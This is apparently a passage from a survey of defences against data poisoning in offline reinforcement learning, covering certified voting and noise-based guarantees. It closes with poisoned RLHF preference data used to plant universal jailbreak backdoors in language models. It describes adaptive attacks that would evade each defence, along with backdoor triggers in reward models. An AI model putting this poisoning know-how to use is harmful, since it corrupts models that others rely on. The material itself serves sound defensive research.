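UWMSG, the neural version of the algorithm, trains ten value networks on the same log and measures uncertainty by how much they disagree. It builds on MSG, an existing offline method whose policy is trained to choose actions with a high average value and little disagreement. UWMSG adds a weight of 1/σ² for each record, where σ is the standard deviation of the ten estimates multiplied by a tuning factor, then clipped to the range 1 to 10. With a factor of 0.5, a record has full weight if the standard deviation is 2 or less, a weight of 1/9 if it is 6, and 1/100 if it is 20 or more.

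Several parts of the proof do not survive this change:

- For a linear model with Gaussian noise, Ye and colleagues prove that the variation in the fitted values matches the theoretical uncertainty. They have no such result for neural networks.
- UWMSG runs the weight calculation once instead of repeating it. For an action that appears only once in the cart's log, the first pass would give a weight of 0.1, while the full procedure would continue to about 0.02.
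- The theory divides each squared error by the uncertainty. The paper's main text does the same with the standard deviation, but its implementation details divide by the square.
- The theorem requires the learner to know the corruption budget ζ. In the experiments, the researchers tuned the factor instead.

The adversary also gains some influence over the weights. In the theory, a record's uncertainty depends only on which states and actions are in the log, so false rewards can't change it. But the ten networks are trained on the false rewards, which therefore affect how much the networks disagree. This may help the defence, because a false record that contradicts similar ones could make the networks disagree. But an adversary might find false records on which the networks agree, and these would keep their full weight.

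### Returns on the D4RL logs

Ye and colleagues corrupted 10% to 30% of the records in three robot logs from D4RL, a standard collection of logs for offline learning. They changed either the reward or the next state (dynamics corruption), at random or adversarially.

Over the 12 tests, UWMSG averaged a return of 2,213, compared with 1,084 for MSG and just over 600 for two other ensemble methods, EDAC and SAC-N. UWMSG had a higher average than MSG in every test. Since MSG is the same method without the weights, this is good evidence that the weighting helps.

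HalfCheetah accounts for about two-thirds of UWMSG's improvement over MSG, partly because its returns are larger. UWMSG's average return was nearly three times MSG's on HalfCheetah, 81% higher on Walker2d, a two-legged robot, and 29% higher on Hopper. Results varied widely between runs. SAC-N, which doesn't use uncertainty weighting, slightly outperformed UWMSG on HalfCheetah when the rewards were random, so weighting was not always necessary.

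The researchers tuned UWMSG separately for each task and attack. A defender who has only a corrupted dataset would find this difficult, because they would have no clean environment in which to compare settings.

### Copying logged actions as a protection

Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, looked for existing methods that resist corruption. They added random noise to the states, actions, rewards or next states in 30% of the logged records from the same three robots. EDAC and MSG lost more than 60% of their performance on average. Behaviour cloning, which copies the logged actions and ignores rewards, lost only 0.4%, but its scores were low to begin with. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) offered the best compromise between robustness and performance.

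IQL also copies logged actions, but it gives more weight to those that seem to have worked well. The weight is e^(βA), where A is how much better an action looks than expected in that state. At β = 3, the value used in the experiments, an action that looks better by 0.5 counts about 4.5 times as much as one that looks as good as expected. Because the policy learns only from logged actions, a false value estimate can't easily lead it to an action that isn't in the dataset.

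Yang and colleagues tested this explanation by keeping IQL's value networks but training the policy to choose the action with the highest estimated value. On logs with mixed corruption, this policy's score fell almost to zero, well below behaviour cloning's.

### A theorem that assumes the values are right

Yang and colleagues also prove a bound for IQL. It compares the policy learned from a falsified log with the one learned from clean data. Apart from ordinary imitation error, the gap in value is at most

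2R/(1 − γ)² · √(Mζ/m),

where R is the largest possible reward, m is the number of records, and M limits how much more often the policies visit any situation than the log does. If total corruption grows more slowly than the log, this term shrinks to zero.

At γ = 0.99, with R and M set to 1, the term is 20,000 · √(ζ/m). Every value lies between −100 and 100, so the true gap can't exceed 200, and the bound is informative only if the average corruption per record, ζ/m, is below 0.0001. If 30% of the records are false and each adds 1 to ζ, the bound is about 11,000.

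The theorem measures false states and actions by the ratio of how often the original policy would choose each action to how often that action appears in the log. In a task with continuous states, nearly every state appears only once, with a single action. All other actions have a frequency of zero in the log, which makes the ratio infinite. Taken literally, the bound is then vacuous even when the log is uncorrupted.

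The theorem also assumes that IQL has found the correct values despite the corruption. That assumption fails in the experiments when the next states are corrupted. IQL scored 1.3 on Hopper in that case, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

### Three changes that make up Robust IQL

False next states cause such damage because the target for each value estimate includes the estimated value of the next state, so a false state can make the target extremely wrong. Yang and colleagues found that dynamics corruption produced many more extreme targets than reward corruption did. Their method, Robust IQL (RIQL), makes three changes.

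RIQL trains its value networks with the Huber loss instead of the squared error. The Huber loss behaves like the squared error up to a threshold δ and grows linearly beyond it, so an extreme target shifts the estimate no more than a moderately wrong one. Suppose 70 clean records give an action a value of 1 and 30 corrupted ones give it −50. Least squares gives an estimate of −14.3, while the Huber loss with δ = 1 gives 0.57. This is much closer to the true value, but the learner would still prefer an alternative worth 0.6. With δ = 0.1, the estimate would be 0.96.

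An accompanying lemma shows that the Huber estimate approaches the true target as data accumulate, even if some errors are enormous. But the lemma assumes that the errors average zero, and an adversary has an incentive to push them in one direction. The proof also assumes a tabular setting, with a separate value for each state-action pair.

Ordinary IQL trains two action-value networks and uses the lower estimate. This usually helps because the networks disagree more about corrupted records, so those records get lower values. Under dynamics corruption, however, repeatedly taking the minimum pushes the estimates further and further down. RIQL instead trains three or five networks and uses a quantile of their estimates between the minimum and the median. If five networks estimate 1, 4, 5, 6 and 9, the minimum is 1, but the 25% quantile is 4.

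A lower estimate also reduces a record's influence on the policy. At β = 3, lowering the advantage A by 1 divides the weight by about 20. The quantile ensemble therefore resembles uncertainty weighting, although RIQL applies the weights when it copies actions instead of when it fits values.

Observation normalisation rescales each sensor reading to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the log. Earlier researchers had found little benefit from this on clean data, but it improved IQL in most tests with corruption, probably because it prevents readings with large values from dominating.

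When Yang and colleagues falsified 20% each of the states, actions, rewards and next states, removing any one of the three changes lowered RIQL's average score, and removing the Huber loss lowered it the most.

### Scores by type of corruption

*Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2024; not the Xu of the reward-poisoning attacks described earlier) tested offline methods on much smaller logs. Its own method, Robust Decision Transformer (RDT), builds on Decision Transformer (DT), which treats control as a prediction problem. DT's network reads a sequence of past states, actions and "returns-to-go", meaning the total reward still to come in the episode, and predicts the next action. After training, the user asks for a high return and the network predicts actions that should lead to it. DT never estimates one value from another,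 so a false next state can't corrupt a chain of value estimates.

The table gives scores averaged over HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper with 30% of the data corrupted. The averages for each type of corruption come from the two papers' scores for each robot. Each cell shows the score under random corruption, then under adversarial corruption.

| Log | What is false | Behaviour cloning | IQL | RIQL | DT | RDT |
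|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | States | 21.5 / 22.9 | 33.5 / 34.4 | 39.4 / 52.2 | – | – |
| Full | Actions | 25.7 / 11.6 | 63.3 / 31.0 | 72.7 / 53.8 | – | – |
| Full | Rewards | 23.8 / 23.8 | 59.1 / 57.8 | 70.5 / 65.0 | – | – |
| Full | Dynamics | 23.8 / 23.8 | 18.6 / 9.3 | 57.6 / 54.0 | – | – |
| One-tenth | States | 8.6 / 9.9 | – | 9.7 / 11.0 | 20.1 / 21.9 | 23.1 / 23.6 |
| One-tenth | Actions | 8.1 / 4.2 | – | 12.8 / 7.1 | 19.3 / 13.4 | 29.5 / 21.6 |
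| One-tenth | Rewards | 10.6 / 10.6 | – | 18.6 / 18.3 | 24.2 / 25.2 | 31.5 / 31.9 |

The smaller datasets have no separate row for dynamics corruption because Xu and colleagues store them as whole episodes. In this format, a corrupted state is also the corrupted next state of the previous step.

On the full logs, RIQL improved on IQL for every type of corruption, and by far the most for dynamics. EDAC averaged 77.1 under random action corruption, slightly above RIQL, but scored close to zero when states or next states were randomly corrupted.

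RIQL's protection weakened when the adversary could make larger changes. When Yang and colleagues doubled the allowed size of the changes to the actions, still in 30% of the records, RIQL's score fell from 66.1 to 7.9 on Walker2d and from 63.6 to 23.8 on Hopper. No other method they tested did well in these two tests either.

### What changes when data are scarce

With a tenth of the data, RIQL's advantage over behaviour cloning almost disappeared on datasets with corrupted states. Some of the drop in scores would have happened without corruption. Behaviour cloning ignores rewards, so its fall from 23.8 to 10.6 in the tests with corrupted rewards must come mainly from the smaller dataset. RIQL's score fell more steeply, from 70.5 to 18.6 under random reward corruption. Learning accurate values appears to need more data than copying actions, although the two papers may also have implemented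 the methods differently.

The smaller logs held few episodes, with HalfCheetah's shrinking from 202 to 20. Xu and colleagues also used logs from a simulated robot hand and a simulated kitchen, one of which contained only 19 episodes. Over all nine tasks, with random corruption, RDT averaged 57.8, DT 45.1, behaviour cloning 31.1, RIQL 29.3 and UWMSG 3.5. UWMSG scored about zero on every task with the hand or the kitchen, but came much closer to RIQL on the three robots.

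The method most closely tied to theory thus did worst when data were scarce. This doesn't contradict its theorem, which requires a well-explored log, but it suggests that the weights can't help much if the ten networks haven't learned useful values.

### How Robust Decision Transformer handles false records

Decision Transformer (DT) had no defence against corruption, yet it outperformed both robust methods on the small datasets. Robust Decision Transformer (RDT) adds three techniques from supervised learning. It also predicts rewards alongside actions, which gives the network another signal to learn from when the actions are corrupted.

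Embedding dropout randomly zeroes some of the numbers in the network's internal representation of each state, action and return-to-go. This discourages the network from relying on any single false detail.

Gaussian weighting gives each record a weight of e^(−βδ²), where δ is the network's current prediction error on that record. At β = 1, an error of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.78, and an error of 2 gives 0.02. This reduces the influence of records that disagree with the network's prediction, whereas uncertainty weighting does so for unfamiliar records. Of the three techniques, Gaussian weighting contributed the most, especially under reward corruption.

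The third technique corrects the log itself. Halfway through training, RDT starts checking actions and rewards against its own predictions and replaces those that are unusually far off with the predicted values. It does not correct states, because they contain too many numbers to predict reliably.

These techniques were particularly useful against adversarial changes to actions, where RDT averaged 45.3 over all nine tasks and DT averaged 22.1. RDT also still worked well when Xu and colleagues disturbed its observations after training. Some of its lead over RIQL comes from its transformer. When they gave RIQL's policy the same transformer, RIQL's overall performance improved considerably but remained below RDT's.

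Xu and colleagues tested RDT, which has no corruption guarantee, using some information that a real defender would lack. They turned on action correction only when the actions were corrupted, and reward correction only when the rewards were. They also changed some settings according to the type of corruption, though they used the same settings for all tasks in a group.

Among later methods, TRACER (2024) uses Bayesian inference to estimate the uncertainty of each action value and gives less weight to records that seem corrupted. A 2025 method repairs the dataset before learning starts, using ambient diffusion, a technique for training generative models on imperfect data. Another method from the same year applies sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for network weights that can change slightly with little effect on the training error.

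### Attacks computed against a different agent

The adversarial tests all corrupt the data in a similar way, without using the defence being tested. The researchers train a separate agent on clean data. They then pick records at random and change the states or actions, within a fixed distance, to minimise the value that agent's value network assigns them. They choose false next states by minimising the value of the agent's next action.

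| Defence | Agent used to compute the attack |
|---|---|
| UWMSG | MSG on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, EDAC on Hopper |
| RIQL | EDAC |
| RDT | IQL |

For UWMSG, the separate agent is at least closely related to the defence. But the comparison may favour UWMSG, because the attack targets MSG, the main baseline. On HalfCheetah, MSG's return under this attack was −87 and UWMSG's was 4,144. On Hopper, where the attack targeted EDAC instead, MSG's return was 718 and UWMSG's was 931.

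Some of these attacks appear weak, judging by the scores in the table. Adversarial changes to the states harmed RIQL less than random noise of the same maximum size. On Walker2d, it scored 28.4 with random noise and 70.0 with the adversarial changes. RIQL's settings differed between the two tests, which may explain part of the difference, but IQL had the same settings in both and also did better under the adversarial changes to Walker2d's states. RDT and DT showed the same pattern on the small logs. Making a state look bad to one agent evidently does not reliably mislead another.

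The adversarial reward attack reverses the sign of the chosen rewards and, in UWMSG's tests, multiplies them by 3 or 5. It involves no optimisation, and the earlier experiments with online agents showed that reward flipping can be an inefficient attack.

Corrupting randomly chosen records also makes defense easier. If 30% of records are corrupted at random, about 70% remain uncorrupted in every well-covered part of the task. An attacker could instead corrupt every record from a region that makes up 30% of the log, and a method that looks for disagreement between similar records would find none.

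An adaptive attacker could exploit the particular weakness of each defence. Against UWMSG, the attacker could search for false records on which the ten networks agree. Against RIQL, they could push many value targets in the same direction by amounts below the Huber threshold. Against RDT, they could supply false actions consistent enough for the network to predict, which RDT would then give nearly full weight and leave uncorrected. No experiment on the three defences includes such an attack, so the damage it would do is unknown.

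### Attacks with other goals

Some attacks on offline logs have different aims or assume different attacker knowledge. In universal black-box reward poisoning, the attacker falsifies the rewards in a log without knowing which offline method the victim will use. BAFFLE and CS-GBA plant backdoors. CS-GBA, from 2026, poisons 5% of the data, compared with the usual 30% in the robustness tests.

The experiments that introduced UWMSG, RIQL and RDT used none of these attacks. Their reward tests used random values and reversed signs, and their logs contained no triggers, so the scores in the table don't measure robustness to backdoors.

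The three defences may not remove a backdoor. In the earlier example of the yellow sticker, the false records agree with one another, so the value networks' estimates should differ little once the networks have learned the pattern. The false rewards are also within the normal range, so the Huber loss has no extreme errors to limit. IQL's weighting would even favour the attacker's action, because it appears to work well. Gaussian weighting might reduce the influence of the triggered records early in training, before the network can predict them, and embedding dropout might weaken a small trigger. Experiments would have to test whether either effect is strong enough.

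Certified training, the subject of the next section, does not depend on the choice of attack in this way.

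## Certificates for policies learned from poisoned logs

A certificate for an offline policy holds however the log is falsified, as long as the attacker changes no more than a stated number of records. It can cover neural networks because the proof makes no assumptions about how a network learns, but assuming so little also keeps the stated number small. On the Atari game Freeway, the first such method tolerates adding or removing at most about 25 runs in a log of 121,892.

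### Fifty policies and a vote

The method comes from image classification. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) trained many classifiers on separate parts of a dataset and let them vote. For at least half of the test images of handwritten digits, they proved that more than 500 false training images would not change the result. For a harder set of small colour photographs, the number was nine.

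Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COPA* (not the Wu of the security survey), adapted this to offline reinforcement learning in four steps:

1. Compute a whole number from each logged run, such as the sum of all its pixel values, and divide it by 50. The remainder decides which of 50 parts the run belongs to.
2. Train one policy on each part with an ordinary offline method.
3. In each state, let the 50 policies vote, and take the action with the most votes. A fixed order of actions settles ties.
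4. Work out how many policies an attacker would have to change to overturn the vote.

The first step assigns each run to a part based only on the run itself, so adding a false run doesn't move the others. Only one part changes, and only the policy trained on it can differ. The proof assumes the worst case, in which that policy does whatever the attacker wants. It also assumes that training is repeatable, so the same part always produces the same policy.

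Suppose 35 of the cart's 50 policies vote for left and 15 for right. Each policy that the attacker turns from left to right narrows the lead of 20 by two, so 10 changes produce a tie. The certificate is 10 if ties go to left and 9 if they go to right. Replacing a run counts as two changes, because it removes a run from one part and may add one to another, so a certificate of 10 covers five replacements.

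The calculation also works when the defender has only the poisoned log. If the policies trained on that log vote 35 to 15 for left, and the attacker made no more changes than the certificate allows, then the policies trained on the clean log would also have chosen left.

Even a unanimous vote of 50 policies gives a certificate of only 25, however large the log is. To tolerate changes to 1% of the Freeway log, or 1,219 runs, the method would need at least 2,438 policies that all agree, each trained on about 50 runs. Finite Aggregation, an extension for classifiers, improves this trade-off by reusing each example in several models (*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, 2022).

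*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a classifier needs n clean examples to get a prediction right, a dataset of N examples can tolerate only on the order of N/n poisoned ones. If the conjecture is true, splitting the data and voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as the classifiers need as few examples as possible to learn.

### From single actions to total reward

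COPA's second certificate is a lower bound on the total reward of a run. A certificate for one state cannot provide this bound, because one changed action leads to different later states. For a given number of changes K, COPA starts at the first state, finds every action that an attacker could make win the vote, and follows each one to the next state. It repeats this until the run ends, and the bound is the lowest total reward it finds.

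With three or more actions, the search has to consider which actions the attacker takes votes from. If the votes are 20, 20 and 10, the attacker needs seven changes to make the third action win, or eight if ties go against it. Five changes would let it tie with either of the other actions alone, but not with both, because it would have 15 votes and the other two would still have 35 between them.

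The search works only if the environment is deterministic and starts from a fixed state, since otherwise one action could lead to many next states. Wu and colleagues suggest that sampling the next states could give a probabilistic version. The number of branches can also grow exponentially with the length of the run, so the search covered 400 steps of Freeway and 75 of Breakout. Without poisoning, the policy earned only 4 points in those Freeway steps and 2 in the Breakout steps. The search covered the full 30 steps of Highway, a driving simulator.

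The bound is probably pessimistic, because the search lets the attacker corrupt a different set of policies at every state. A real attacker falsifies the log once, so the same policies stay corrupted throughout.

### Votes that carry over from earlier steps

Some states are easier to attack because the policies disagree there. Wu and colleagues tried to protect these states by also counting votes from the preceding steps. In their example, six policies split three to three on the current step, and a single change can overturn the result. The votes over the last seven steps are 36 to 6, which raises the certificate from 0 to 2.

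At each step, a third version chooses how far back to look by picking the window with the largest average lead. In the same example, its certificate is only 1, because an attacker can also influence the choice of window.

The table compares policies trained with DQN on 50 parts. Each cell with two figures shows the clean score, then the average number of changes that the certificate for a single action tolerates.

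| Task | Ordinary training | Current step only | Last four steps | Variable window, up to five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 12.0 | 11.0 / 16.8 | 11.7 / 17.2 | 11.9 / 16.9 |
| Breakout | 97.6 | 60.3 / 2.1 | 15.0 / 1.9 | 45.0 / 1.6 |
| Highway | 28.9 | 29.1 / 7.2 | 13.4 / 6.3 | 22.5 / 6.3 |

Counting votes from earlier steps helped slightly on Freeway, where the agent crosses a road and usually just keeps moving forward. On Breakout and Highway, it lowered both the score and the average certificate. The Highway agent has to react to traffic, and votes from earlier steps can delay its reaction by outweighing the current ones. It changed its action on 56% of steps with the single-step vote and on 26% with the four-step vote.

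Splitting the data lowered the score only slightly on Freeway and apparently not at all on Highway. The drop on Breakout looks large, but its true size is uncertain because the ordinary policy's score had a standard deviation of 117.

Wu and colleagues gave each of the 50 policies as many training updates as the single ordinary policy, so training takes about 50 times as much computation. Running the variable-window version for up to 1,000 steps took 79 seconds on Freeway and 108 on Breakout, compared with 2.5 and 2.0 seconds for one policy.

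### Noise that limits each record

A later defence gets its certificates from differential privacy, a technique developed for publishing statistics without revealing whether any one person's record was in the data. A randomised training method is differentially private if changing one record barely changes the probability of any result. This limits what an attacker can achieve by falsifying a few records.

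*Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence based on this idea. In every update, the training program shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, so that no single record can move the weights far. It then adds random noise, scaled by a setting σ, to hide most of each record's remaining influence. To protect whole runs instead of single steps, it calculates one update per run and limits that update's length.

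If P is the probability of some result with the clean log and P′ the probability with the poisoned one, privacy guarantees that

P′ ≤ e^ε · P + δ,

and the same with P and P′ exchanged. Here ε is the privacy loss, not the contaminated fraction, and it grows with the number of changed records. The other term, δ, is a small allowance for rare failures. With δ = 0 and ε = 0.1, an attack could raise a probability of 0.5 to at most about 0.55.

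For a single state, the question is which action a policy trained this way prefers. Suppose the policy prefers left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3. If we ignore δ, an attack can lower the probability of left to 0.7e^(−ε) and raise that of right to 0.3e^ε. Left stays ahead as long as ε is below about 0.42, so the certificate is the largest number of changes to the logs that keeps ε under this limit.

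The defender has to estimate these probabilities by training many policies, and Liu and colleagues trained 50. A vote of 35 to 15 would give no certificate. Even if left and right were equally likely, left would get 35 or more votes about one time in 300, and the paper's confidence level allows an error of only one in 1,000. With two actions, the vote must be at least 37 to 13 for the method to certify anything. COPA avoids this problem because it counts the votes of particular policies instead of estimating probabilities.

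The second certificate covers the expected return. If J is the expected return with the clean log and b the largest possible return, then with the poisoned log it is at least

e^(−ε) · (J − bδ).

With a negligible δ, the policy is guaranteed to keep half of its return as long as ε is below 0.69. This certificate requires no search through possible runs, so it also covers random environments, full-length episodes and continuous actions. Liu and colleagues computed it for DQN and C51 on Atari games and for IQL on the simulated robot HalfCheetah.

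The size of a certificate depends heavily on how the proof adds up the privacy loss over thousands of updates. The formulas above use approximate differential privacy, the common definition. Rényi differential privacy, a stricter way of tracking the loss, gives much larger certificates. For DQN on Freeway with the same noise (σ = 2), the average certificate was 58.7 runs with Rényi differential privacy and 0.7 with approximate differential privacy.

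### The two methods on the same logs

Liu and colleagues also ran COPA on their own logs, using 50 parts and the single-step vote. The table shows the results for DQN when an attacker changes whole runs. The noise-based certificates use the Rényi method.

| Game | Training | Clean score | Changes tolerated, average over states | Changes tolerated, best state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | No defence | 20.1 | – | – |
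| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 | 13 |
| Freeway | Noise, σ = 2 | 16.6 | 58.7 | 66 |
| Freeway | Noise, σ = 3 | 16.0 | 102.4 | 136 |
| Breakout | No defence | 385.4 | – | – |
| Breakout | COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 | 25 |
| Breakout | Noise, σ = 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.6 | 99 |
| Breakout | Noise, σ = 2 | 268.4 | 16.9 | 117 |

At about the same clean score, the noise-based method tolerated nearly six times as many changes as COPA on Freeway. On Breakout, it tolerated only slightly more on average, although four times as many in the best state. COPA counts a replaced run as two changes, while Liu and colleagues count it as one, so the noise-based method's advantage against replaced runs may be larger than these figures imply.

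Liu and colleagues also report a much wider gap in percentages. On Freeway, they guarantee at least half the return with 7.17% of the runs poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. Most of this difference comes from the size of the logs. Their Freeway log has 976 runs, so 7.17% is about 70 runs. COPA's original log has 121,892, so 0.008% is about ten. The newer method therefore tolerates about seven times as many poisoned runs as COPA, rather than 900 times. On Breakout, the same conversion gives about 75 runs for the newer method and 16 for COPA.

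The two figures are also hard to compare because COPA's applies to one particular run of 400 steps, while the newer one applies to the average return over full episodes. This makes the newer guarantee more useful, even though the percentages exaggerate the improvement.

### A few false steps in every run

COPA counts a run as changed whether the attacker invents all of it or edits a single reward. If an attacker alters one step in every run, the whole log therefore counts as changed, and the certificate guarantees nothing. Even 26 false steps, one in each of 26 parts, could in the worst case give an attacker control of most of the 50 policies.

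The noise-based method has a separate certificate that counts changed steps. For DQN on Freeway at σ = 2, it tolerates an average of 146 changed steps in a log of two million. Changing one step in each of the log's 976 runs would far exceed that. On Breakout at σ = 1.5, it tolerates an average of eight changed steps, while changing one step per run would alter 3,648.

Which certificate is more useful depends on the attacker. Someone who controls a few of the vehicles that collect the data can falsify whole runs, but only a few of them, while someone who can edit the finished log can spread small changes over all of it. The second attacker is harder to guard against, since on Freeway the certificate for whole runs covers 59 runs, or about 120,000 steps, while the certificate for scattered steps covers 146 steps.

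Both certificates allow much less corruption than the tests of uncertified offline methods, which falsified 10% to 30% of the records, or at least 200,000 steps in a log of two million. Backdoor attacks can come closer to the certified range. The lowest poisoning limit in the SleeperNets tests would allow 100 poisoned steps in a log of this size.

### When the observation contains a trigger

The certificate for a single action holds for any observation, including one with a trigger. Suppose an attacker replaces ten of the 33,000 cart runs from the earlier example with runs whose records contain a yellow sticker. The changes reach at most 20 of the 50 parts, so at least 30 policies are trained only on clean runs. If all 50 policies would have turned left at the stickered dock after training on the clean log, at least 30 still do, and the backdoor fails whatever the ten runs contain.

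Unlike the filter proved for triggers, the vote does not depend on what the trigger looks like.

The guarantee depends on how the clean policies would react to the trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states explicitly that, for classifiers, the guarantee requires a trigger that does not work when the training data are clean. An unfamiliar image may confuse even policies trained on clean data. If the clean vote at the stickered dock were 26 to 24, two false runs could reverse it. An attacker could therefore look for a trigger that divides the clean policies, and would then need very little poison.

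The guarantees for total reward are narrower because both methods define the return in a clean environment. Like regret bounds, these guarantees do not cover triggered observations. Neither method covers an attacker who changes the training program, and Wu and colleagues warn users not to rely on their certificate in that case.

### Stable policies that perform badly

A certificate guarantees that poisoning won't change an action, but the action may be wrong even without poisoning. A program that ignores the log and always turns right has a perfect certificate, because false data can't affect it. If the clean log never shows the cart using the ramp, all 50 policies may agree on the corridor.

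The experiments contain milder examples. With C51 on Breakout, raising the noise from σ = 1 to σ = 2 increased the average certificate from 3.9 runs to 21.7 but lowered the clean score from 369 to 103. The undefended policy scored 389. Choosing among these policies by certificate alone would therefore select the one with the lowest clean score.

The return certificate avoids part of this problem, because a policy with a low return can't have a high lower bound. On HalfCheetah, the average return fell from 96.5 without noise to 90.5, 87.0 and 83.4 as σ rose from 1 to 3. Liu and colleagues suggest adjusting the noise during training instead of keeping it constant, which might reduce this drop in return.

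### How close attacks come to the limit

Wu and colleagues prove that their certificate for the single-step vote is tight, meaning that one change beyond the certified number can overturn the action. But the proof uses a specially constructed learner that finds the most similar state in its data and copies the action with the highest reward. In the proof, the attacker adds one record with an enormous reward to each part it wants to control. A neural network trained with DQN may need many false runs before its vote changes, in which case the real limit is higher than the certified one. The COPA experiments calculate certificates but do not include attacks.

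Liu and colleagues attacked their HalfCheetah policies, trained with σ = 2. Some attacks replaced the rewards in the chosen runs with random numbers between −1 and 1, and others reversed the rewards' signs. The average return without poisoning was 87.0.

| Runs poisoned | Guaranteed return | Return with random rewards | Return with reversed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 of 2,000 | 48.8 | 79.7 | 68.5 |
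| 400 of 2,000 | 23.2 | 75.9 | 61.0 |

The policies' returns stayed well above the guarantee, and reversed rewards did more damage than random ones. At 20% poisoning, the guarantee is only about a quarter of the clean return, but it is still informative, unlike the regret bounds at this scale.

The gap between the guaranteed and measured returns may exist because the proof is pessimistic or because the attacks were weak. Both attacks changed only rewards, kept them within an ordinary range and were designed without regard to how the defence works. An attacker who knew about the noise could try to make all the false runs push the weights in one direction, so that their effects add up while the noise averages out. Until someone tries such an attack, the measured returns can't show how much of the gap is safety margin.

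### Why online training needs a different proof

Both methods start from a log that changes only where the attacker alters it. In online training, however, the learner collects its own data. One false reward early on may make the cart prefer the corridor, and every state, action and reward it records after that may differ from what it would have recorded without the attack.

COPA's count then fails, because the clean and poisoned data no longer differ by only a handful of runs. If 50 policies learn from one shared stream of experience, a single false record can eventually affect all of them. The noise-based proof has the same problem, because it limits the influence of one record on the weights, which is not enough if the changed weights then produce new records.

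A designer could train 50 learners separately, each in its own copy of the environment, and have them vote on each action. An attacker who compromised ten of them could not change the result of any vote won by more than 20. But this would multiply the amount of data collection and training, and the certificate would limit the number of compromised learners rather than the number of false records. It would not cover an attacker who altered a simulator shared by all 50 learners.

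## Poisoned preference data in language model training

Developers often tune a language model by fitting a reward model to a fixed log of human comparisons, then using online reinforcement learning to make the language model score well on that reward model. A rater who falsifies comparisons can therefore corrupt the reward. Theorists have proved robustness guarantees for this case, but the guarantees are vacuous at the size of a language model. In one set of experiments, falsifying 0.5% of the comparisons corrupted a reward model, while corrupting the language model trained on it took about 5%.

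### From human comparisons to a tuned model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually has four stages:

1. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on example conversations.
2. The model writes two answers to each prompt, and a rater picks the better one.
3. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to give the chosen answer a higher score.
4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the language model towards higher scores. A penalty keeps it close to the model from the first stage.

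The third stage relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)). Here r is the reward and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If A's reward is higher by 1, raters choose it about 73% of the time.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the logged pairs. Its loss for a pair with chosen answer A and rejected answer B is

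−log σ(β[log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))]),

where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the starting model, and β is a constant. The loss falls when A becomes more likely relative to B.

DPO trains the language model directly on the attacker's comparisons, whereas PPO trains it on its own new answers, which the attacker neither writes nor labels.

### A guarantee for falsified comparisons

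Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, proved what they believe are the first guarantees for this problem. They use the ε-contamination model, in which an adversary may change the rater's choice, the features of the two runs, or both, in a fraction ε of the comparisons. The task is a linear MDP with known features, so the true reward is also linear.

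The method first fits the reward by trimmed maximum likelihood. It alternates between fitting the reward parameters to the comparisons it has kept and keeping the fraction 1 − ε of comparisons that are most likely under those parameters. A corruption-robust offline method then learns a policy for that reward. When the log covers less of the task, the method also includes other plausible rewards and optimizes the policy to do well even under the least favourable of them.

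The gap between the best policy and the learned one depends on what the log covers. The table leaves out constants and some slowly growing factors.

| What the log must cover | Order of the gap |
|---|---|
| Every direction in feature space, by at least ξ | (H³ + √(Hd)) · ε/ξ |
| The directions that matter for a good policy, up to a ratio α | H²dκ√(αε) + H^(5/4) d^(3/4) (αε)^(1/4) |
| The average features of the best policy, up to a limit ν | νκH²d^(3/2) √ε |

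The constant κ is large if raters are almost certain about some comparisons.

To apply this to a language model, one can treat a whole answer as a single action, so that H = 1, and take d = 4,096, a common width for a network with seven billion parameters. The features have length at most 1, so the difference between two answers has a squared length of at most 4. This squared length is spread over 4,096 directions, so ξ is at most 4/4,096. The first theorem requires ξ to be at least 5ε, so at most one comparison in 5,120 can be false. It also needs on the order of d/ε² comparisons, or about 10¹¹ at that level of corruption.

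The third bound requires less coverage, but at ε = 0.5%, with ν and κ set to 1, it is about 18,500. Rewards in this setting lie between −64 and 64, so the gap cannot exceed 128. The bound falls below 128 only if the adversary corrupts fewer than one comparison in four million.

Mandal and colleagues report only preliminary simulations in a large grid world and leave language models to future work. In later theoretical work, *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) extends the problem to several agents. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) bounds the number of comparisons an attacker needs to impose a chosen policy, for both RLHF and DPO.

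### A corrupted reward model and a safer language model

Rando and Tramèr (2023) measured the effects of poisoned data on the reward model and the tuned model separately in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. Their attacker is a rater who adds a secret trigger to some prompts and marks the more harmful answer as better. They simulated this by altering a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons, and trained LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

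The table shows how often the reward model gave the safer answer the higher score.

| Comparisons poisoned | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

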